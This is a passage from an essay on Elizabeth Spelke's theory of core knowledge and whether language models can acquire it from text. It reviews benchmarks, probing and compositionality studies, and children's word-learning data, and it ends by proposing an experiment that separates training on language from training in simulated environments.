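In 2024, Spelke withdrew part of the claim in response to experiments by Lin and Dillon, who showed people two connected line segments. People connected the segments when told that the figure was an incomplete object, but continued the pattern when told that it was an incomplete path or an abstract pattern. Spelke accepts that ordinary language can activate core knowledge, though it may do so indirectly, through explicit concepts that people have built on that knowledge.

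This concession does not help an LLM much. The people in the experiments already had core knowledge, so the words only had to activate it. The experiments do not show that words can convey this knowledge to a learner that has none.

Spelke also observes that the shortest and most frequent function words in the world's languages tend to have meanings that map onto core knowledge, because speakers draw on those concepts constantly. She adds that core knowledge informs what people say, even though they never state it. An LLM learns from patterns in how people write, so it does not depend on explicit statements. If writers consistently describe objects as staying where someone left them, a model can learn that pattern without reading the principle. The pessimistic argument is weakest where it infers that nothing could learn core knowledge from text because nobody states it.

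Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, suggest that an LLM may have absorbed core knowledge but be unable to use it. Details of a recipe or a historical event probably cluster inside the network, which makes them easy to retrieve. But the principle that an object stays the same while its appearance changes is implicit in a vast number of examples and stands out in none of them. A model may therefore store the principle too diffusely to apply it reliably.

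This differs from Spelke's point, and the difference matters for training. A model needs another source if text lacks the information, but different training on the same kind of text might be enough if the information is there and just hard to retrieve.

### Why text may be enough

Spelke's theory also supports an optimistic view of LLMs. In her account, the common words of a language, shaped by generations of speakers, lead children to useful concepts. The learning mechanisms she relies on here are general and favour simple, frequent events. They don't seem to require a child, so common words could lead an LLM to useful concepts too.

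She has also loosened her definition of learning, which used to refer to a learner's perceptual encounters with things. In 2024 she changed "perceptual" to "informational" to include learning from text, television or testimony. She was correcting a flaw in her book, not discussing machines, but the new wording does not exclude a learner that knows about objects only from reading.

In Spelke's account, though, speech mainly helps a child choose among combinations whose parts come from core knowledge. An LLM would have to recover those parts as well. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that it can recover a great deal. They do not discuss core knowledge or the combination thesis, and they cite Spelke only as a co-author of the study of number in Nicaraguan homesigners.

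Few people could invent number words, but most learn them easily once the words exist, and every language contains thousands of such abstractions. Learning a language therefore provides a compressed model of the world as people see it. An LLM has to predict text about everything from recipes to scientific findings, and a very effective way to do that is to learn the structure of what the text describes, including how things look and what causes what.

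Lupyan et al. also point to two abilities that researchers had considered necessary for learning a language. One is systematicity, which means that anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". The other is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. An untrained network has almost none of either ability, and LLMs acquire both through exposure to language. If that is right, a learner can pick up at least part of the ability to combine concepts from text, without any language-specific machinery.

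The evidence from people in Lupyan et al. suggests that language changes which features a person can pick out. People with aphasia can have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. People also learn named categories more easily than unnamed ones, even when their other experience is the same. Lupyan et al. conclude that the abstractions in language help people form useful models of the world, though the thinking itself need not be in words.

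They have not yet directly tested this by comparing neural networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They expect the networks without language to struggle with analogies, with sophisticated understanding of other minds, and with learning the many skills unrelated to survival.

They also expect data other than language to be sufficient, and usually better, for producing the kinds of intelligence that other animals have. Spelke says that humans share core knowledge with other animals, so the argument of Lupyan et al. is stronger for the concepts she thinks language helps to build than for core knowledge itself.

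The idea of compression can also work against them. A compressed message can omit whatever the receiver will fill in. If every human listener already has core knowledge, a language shaped for efficient communication can leave most of it unstated. A model would then have to reconstruct core knowledge from its effects on what people do say. Perhaps a powerful enough learner can do this, but the efficiency of language does not by itself show that it can.

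### Supplying the content another way

If text is a poor source, engineers could give a model its content by other means. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who works closely with Spelke, argues for this approach. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) does not cite her, but its account of the mind resembles hers. Tenenbaum holds that intelligence starts with an ability to model the world and choose actions that are likely to succeed. Mice have this ability without language, and with brains about a thousandth the size of a human's. Language then lets people recombine pieces of the models they already have and learn new models from one another.

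Unlike Spelke in 2003, Tenenbaum thinks people form combined thoughts in an inner language of thought. He represents this language with probabilistic programs, which describe how a situation might have come about and calculate which possibilities are likely. People translate English into the inner language and back. If he is right, natural language helps people build combined thoughts, but the inner language holds them, as critics of Spelke's reply to Fodor have suspected.

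His group has tried this division of labour on a small scale. An earlier program predicted whether a stack of blocks would fall by simulating the next few moments, and its predictions closely matched people's judgements, including some of their mistakes. The researchers then replaced the pictures with verbal descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table, and asked whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. An LLM translated each description into code, and a simulator ran the code. The results predicted people's answers almost as well as the picture version had.

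But people had written at least part of the code for the simulated world. The experiment shows that an LLM works well with a physical model supplied by someone else, but it can't show that an LLM is unable to learn such a model from text. Tenenbaum accepts that his approach doesn't yet explain how a mind gets this code without a programmer.

In a second prototype, the LLM supplies much more. The system answers questions about team sports, such as how strong Sam is, given who won several canoe races. The LLM first proposes in English what might matter, for instance that stronger athletes tend to put in more effort. The system then turns these proposals into a small program and calculates an answer. If a question mentions that one player has just had an energy drink, the system can add that to its model. When questions included unexpected details like this, its judgements were much closer to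 people's than those of an LLM reasoning in words alone.

This result partly supports the optimistic reading, because the knowledge about effort and strength came from an LLM's training, while the program added a consistent way of reasoning with it. At least for sport, the LLM seems to have had the relevant knowledge but needed help using it.

Tenenbaum also points to the uneven abilities of LLMs. He notes that in December 2025 an OpenAI model got a perfect score on one of the hardest mathematics contests for American high school students, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. His examples don't cover newer models. It's also unclear from such failures whether a model lacks a basic piece of knowledge or has it and fails to apply it.

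Luo, Li and Deng attribute the unevenness to missing core knowledge. They argue that people's complex skills grow out of simple ones, so a model that learns only the complex ones will fail when the details of a problem change. They think nothing in the design of current models rules out core knowledge. They propose training multimodal models, which learn from images or video as well as text, on huge numbers of computer-generated psychology experiments. In one of these, Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, a child looks at a model of three mountains and chooses the picture that shows what a doll on another side would see. Software would vary the scenery, the viewpoint and the questions.

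Luo and colleagues had not tested this when they proposed it. Even if a model trained this way passed, it might have learned only to solve three-mountain problems. The task would also be much less useful as a test, because the model would have practised it.

Their idea of core knowledge is also looser than Spelke's. They cite her 2003 chapter for core knowledge but omit its argument about language. They include in core knowledge how its domains relate to one another, whereas Spelke's thesis begins with systems that do not readily combine. They also include the ability to work out how a scene looks to someone else, which they say children master at about three, but Spelke's core systems function from an infant's first informative encounters with the things they represent. A model that fails the three-mountain task may therefore have the equivalent of core knowledge in Spelke's sense but lack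 something that children develop later.

The two readings make different predictions about LLMs' mistakes. If text lacks the content, LLMs should write fluently about objects and places but go wrong when an answer depends on something people never bother to mention. Training on images or simulations should help most with those cases. If a strong learner can recover the content, the mistakes should become rarer as models get better at learning from text alone.

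Neither reading gives a reason to expect an LLM to show the signature limits of core knowledge. Most text comes from people who combined their concepts long ago, and they do not write as if a duck and a shoe might be the same object. So a model could learn a lot about objects without having anything like an infant's object system. The combination thesis cannot settle whether that would be enough for human-like thought, because it rests on studies of people, who in Spelke's view all have the core systems.

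## Tests of core knowledge and composition in AI models

Most tests of core knowledge use pictures or videos, so researchers can give them only to multimodal models and cannot easily tell how much of a model's success comes from language. To learn what language alone provides, they have to test text-only models.

### A benchmark of twelve abilities

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests 230 multimodal models on 1,503 new questions, called CoreCognition. Each question comes with images or a video and a fixed set of answers. In one kind, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them, and the model has to pick the cup with the ball. Twenty online workers who answered the questions averaged 87 per cent, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 75.

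The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 12 abilities.

| Ability | What a question tests | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | A hidden object still exists | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Continuity | An object stays in one piece as it moves or passes behind something | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Spatiality | Basic geometry of the surroundings | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Perspective-taking | What someone else can see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
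| Intuitive physics | How things fall, move and collide | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Intentionality | What someone is trying to do | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Tool use | Which object will do a job | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Li and colleagues arranged the abilities by the stages of Jean Piaget's theory, which runs from what infants learn through their senses to abstract reasoning. The models did worst on the early abilities, while people did well at every stage. But this pattern depends partly on Piaget's order. The benchmark puts understanding intentions in the last stage, and the best models matched or beat people on it. In Spelke's theory, infants already represent the goals of agents. Of the early abilities she lists, the models had trouble following hidden objects but not recognizing goals.

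The questions also demand more than an infant knows. The researchers made them harder than the original experiments with children because LLMs have much adult knowledge. Even people got only 76 per cent of the spatial questions right. A model that gets one wrong may have misread a difficult picture, and doesn't necessarily lack knowledge that every baby has.

Larger models did not reliably do better on the early abilities. The open-source models had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For seven of the nine early- and middle-stage abilities, accuracy rose less with size than it did for the late-stage abilities. Larger models did worse at perspective-taking. On 10 of the 12 abilities, models that write out their reasoning before answering did no better than similar models that don't.

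Adding a short explanation of the concept behind each question raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent. Luo, Li and Deng, who worked on the benchmark, have suggested that models hold core knowledge in a form that is hard to retrieve. This result fits their suggestion, but the explanations may also have simply made the questions clearer.

### The bridge that really does get narrower

To find out whether models were relying on familiar patterns, Li and colleagues made 45 pairs of nearly identical questions with opposite answers. One pair starts with a picture of a bridge running out to sea. The bridge has a constant width, but its sides converge in the picture, and the model has to decide whether it really gets narrower. A model can get this right because it understands that distance makes things look smaller, or because its training data included many similar pictures with the same answer.

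The researchers then altered the bridge so that it really did taper, without changing the viewpoint or the surroundings. A model that understands the effect of distance and examines the picture should get both versions right. A model that is repeating a familiar answer will get only the original right. A model that thinks distant things are physically smaller will get only the altered version right, and for the wrong reason.

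GPT-4o failed the altered version. It said that converging lines create an illusion of narrowing, which was true of the first bridge but not of this one. So GPT-4o stated the right principle but did not combine it with what the picture showed.

Most models beat chance on both versions across the 45 pairs, but almost none did equally well on both, whereas people do. Some of the largest models were among those that relied most on shortcuts. The 45 pairs cover 12 abilities, an average of fewer than four each, which is too few to tell which abilities depend on shortcuts.

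### Newer multimodal models

CoreCognition tested models from 2025 and earlier. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison for early 2026, with 388 picture puzzles of a sort that young children can solve with little or no language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults got 94.1 per cent right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 49.7 per cent. In a pilot study, Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. On counting three-dimensional blocks, the best model got 20.5 per cent and people got everything right.

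*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on an adult intelligence test. Models often reached the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory but did much worse at perceptual reasoning. The study describes this divide as a fundamental limitation, but its comparison used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

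Later results make that conclusion doubtful. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 85.7 on BabyVision when it could run Python code. A program can enlarge part of a picture or trace a line, so this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. Even so, the gap between the best model and adults shrank from 44 points to about 8 in under a year. Training and tools could supply much of what multimodal models lacked in January.

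BabyVision is a weaker test of Spelke's theory than its name suggests, because Chen and colleagues took its categories partly from textbooks for children under 12. Its tasks include solving mazes, which is not core knowledge in Spelke's sense.

### What researchers have found in text-only models

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether text-only models had learned how directions and colours relate to one another. They drew a small grid in text characters, gave a model a few examples of a direction such as "left", and tested it on related directions such as "right". They ran a similar test with colours, written as numerical codes. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 got several directions and colours right without being given examples of them. A model could match a whole set of words to the grid from a few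 examples only if it had already learned from text how those words were related.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names to Llama 2, a family of text-only models, and recorded the activity inside the network. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that turned this activity into latitude and longitude. The probe also worked for places they had not used to fit it, so the activity contained a rough map.

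But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the map. If people write about Lyon and Marseille in similar ways, the two names will produce similar activity in the network. A probe can extract geography from that similarity even if the model never uses it to answer questions. Researchers can check whether the model uses the map by changing the activity and seeing whether its answers change to match.

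In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three LLMs represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They could steer a model's answers to sums by replacing some of its internal activity with values calculated from the helix. These models therefore use numerical structure that they learned from text.

That structure is unlike Spelke's core number system, which represents sizes only approximately. Number is also an unusually easy case for a text-only model because numerals, unlike walls and colours, are part of the text. Success with sums therefore doesn't show that a model can learn as much about a blue wall.

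### Joining familiar parts in new ways

A system can have the parts without being able to combine them. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this ability proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans. The test uses a language with ten names and ten predicates, which are words such as "sleeps" that describe whatever the name refers to. Together they make 100 sentences. A speaker might have memorised 100 separate meanings, or might know the 20 words and a rule for joining them, and would use the 100 sentences the same way. But after learning one sentence with an eleventh name, only a speaker who knows the rule can immediately understand that name with the other nine predicates.

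For decades, critics such as Jerry Fodor argued that neural networks could not explain compositional ability, because nothing in their design makes them reuse parts. Russin and colleagues review evidence that networks can acquire this ability through metalearning, in which a network practises many related tasks and gets better at learning new ones. They suggest that training an LLM on text has a similar effect.

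Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested composition with shapes in *Enabling Systematic Generalization in Abstract Spatial Reasoning through Meta-Learning for Compositionality*. Models were shown simple changes to a shape, such as a shift or a rotation, and had to predict the result of new combinations. A small network trained on this kind of problem did far better than GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. So an ordinary type of network could learn to combine these changes, but the general-purpose models of early 2025 did not do so reliably.

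Text-only models trained on limited material also have trouble going beyond it. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that covered only the US elementary-school curriculum, up to fifth grade. Larger models did better on the mathematics in that curriculum but improved little on problems that needed more advanced material. The models may have lacked some of the concepts that more advanced mathematics introduces, so this result need not be a failure of composition.

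Current models have gone far beyond these tests in mathematics. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. He also describes a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, generated the main ideas.

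A new proof combines known definitions and rules in an order nobody has tried before, so a model cannot have memorised it, and a single bad step can invalidate it. These results show that neural networks can compose, at least in mathematics. They show very little about grounding, because a model can prove a theorem about polynomials without connecting any of its symbols to anything physical.

Controlling a robot is better evidence of grounding. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. To succeed, a model has to connect its instructions with the robot's movements and surroundings, which is a practical kind of grounding, though only in a simulation. But the leading general-purpose models learn from images as well as text,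 so the result cannot show that language alone was enough.

These results don't show that models acquired these abilities the way children do, because a model could reach the same answers differently. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Tenenbaum points out that AI systems predict how proteins fold better than biologists do, without knowing what a cell or a body is. He says children are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on them. The CoreCognition results suggest that models develop differently, because their scores on permanence, continuity and spatiality were only weakly related to their scores on most of the advanced abilities.

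### How much language each learner needs

Children also learn from far less language than language models do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three. Developers routinely train models on trillions of words, and one trillion is 25,000 times 40 million. Even the elementary-school material used to train the *LittleLearner* models contained 88 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

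Frank used parents' reports on 1,841 children to study how this learning speeds up. In his model, a child's chance of saying a word depends on the word's difficulty and the child's ability, which grows with age:

ability = starting efficiency + κ × log(age ÷ reference age) + a constant

The number κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, a child gets as much from each hour of language at age three as at age one. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds of saying a given word by 2 to the power of κ, so the odds double when κ is 1. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children, and even the lowest estimate means the odds rise about 1,500-fold. A preschooler may learn "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo, even though a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it.

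Frank then trained text-only GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. κ stayed at about 1 for these models, even when he trained separate models on larger and larger samples. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that Frank said GPT-2 trained on 30 million words becomes "a nonsense generator".

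Frank's study does not establish why children's learning speeds up. Their memory and processing improve with age, and they also use words they know to work out new ones. Only the second of these explanations gives language a role like the one in Spelke's theory. Core knowledge might give children a head start, but it would not by itself explain the acceleration, because Spelke holds that the core systems keep the same limits throughout life.

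Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland notes that children learn through all their senses and by exploring. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's language input, calls for research on what children see and do as they hear language.

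### An experiment that could test the thesis

To test the combination thesis in a model, researchers would have to vary language and other experience separately. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) did part of this in *Visual grounding helps learn word meanings in low-data regimes*. They trained language models with and without images and found that images helped the models learn word meanings mainly when they had little text to train on. However, the study examined word learning, which is different from combining what two separate systems represent.

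A fuller experiment could start with four copies of the same untrained network. The first would learn from simulated rooms and objects. In some tasks it would find things by the shape of a room, and in others it would sort things by colour, but no task would require both. The second would learn only from text, which would include phrases such as "left of the long wall" and "the blue cup" but never describe anything as left or right of a coloured object. The third would get both kinds of training, and the fourth would get unrelated training of the same length.

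All four would then control a simulated body in a version of the reorientation task, in a square room with one blue wall and a toy hidden at the wall's left end. Each would get the same brief practice with the body's sensors and movements, so that even the text-only copy could attempt the task. The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Training | If combining needs both language and non-linguistic content | If combining does not need language | If text can supply the content |
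|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rooms and objects only | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Text only | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A fifth copy could learn from the rooms and objects and from the same text with the words in each sentence shuffled, which would keep every word but remove the grammar. If it did as well as the copy trained on normal text, grammar would not be what enables the model to combine representations, contrary to Spelke's thesis. The researchers should also record how many attempts each copy needs and whether it can immediately apply what it has learned to a red wall or to the right-hand end, because Spelke has accepted that animals can combine representations slowly without language.

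The experiment would also need a version with barriers between the systems, since an ordinary network has none. One part of the network would handle shape and another colour, and they could exchange information only through a third part. The researchers would train that third part on language in some copies and on an equal amount of non-linguistic material in others. If only the copies trained on language found the toy, the result would support the thesis much more strongly than any benchmark score.
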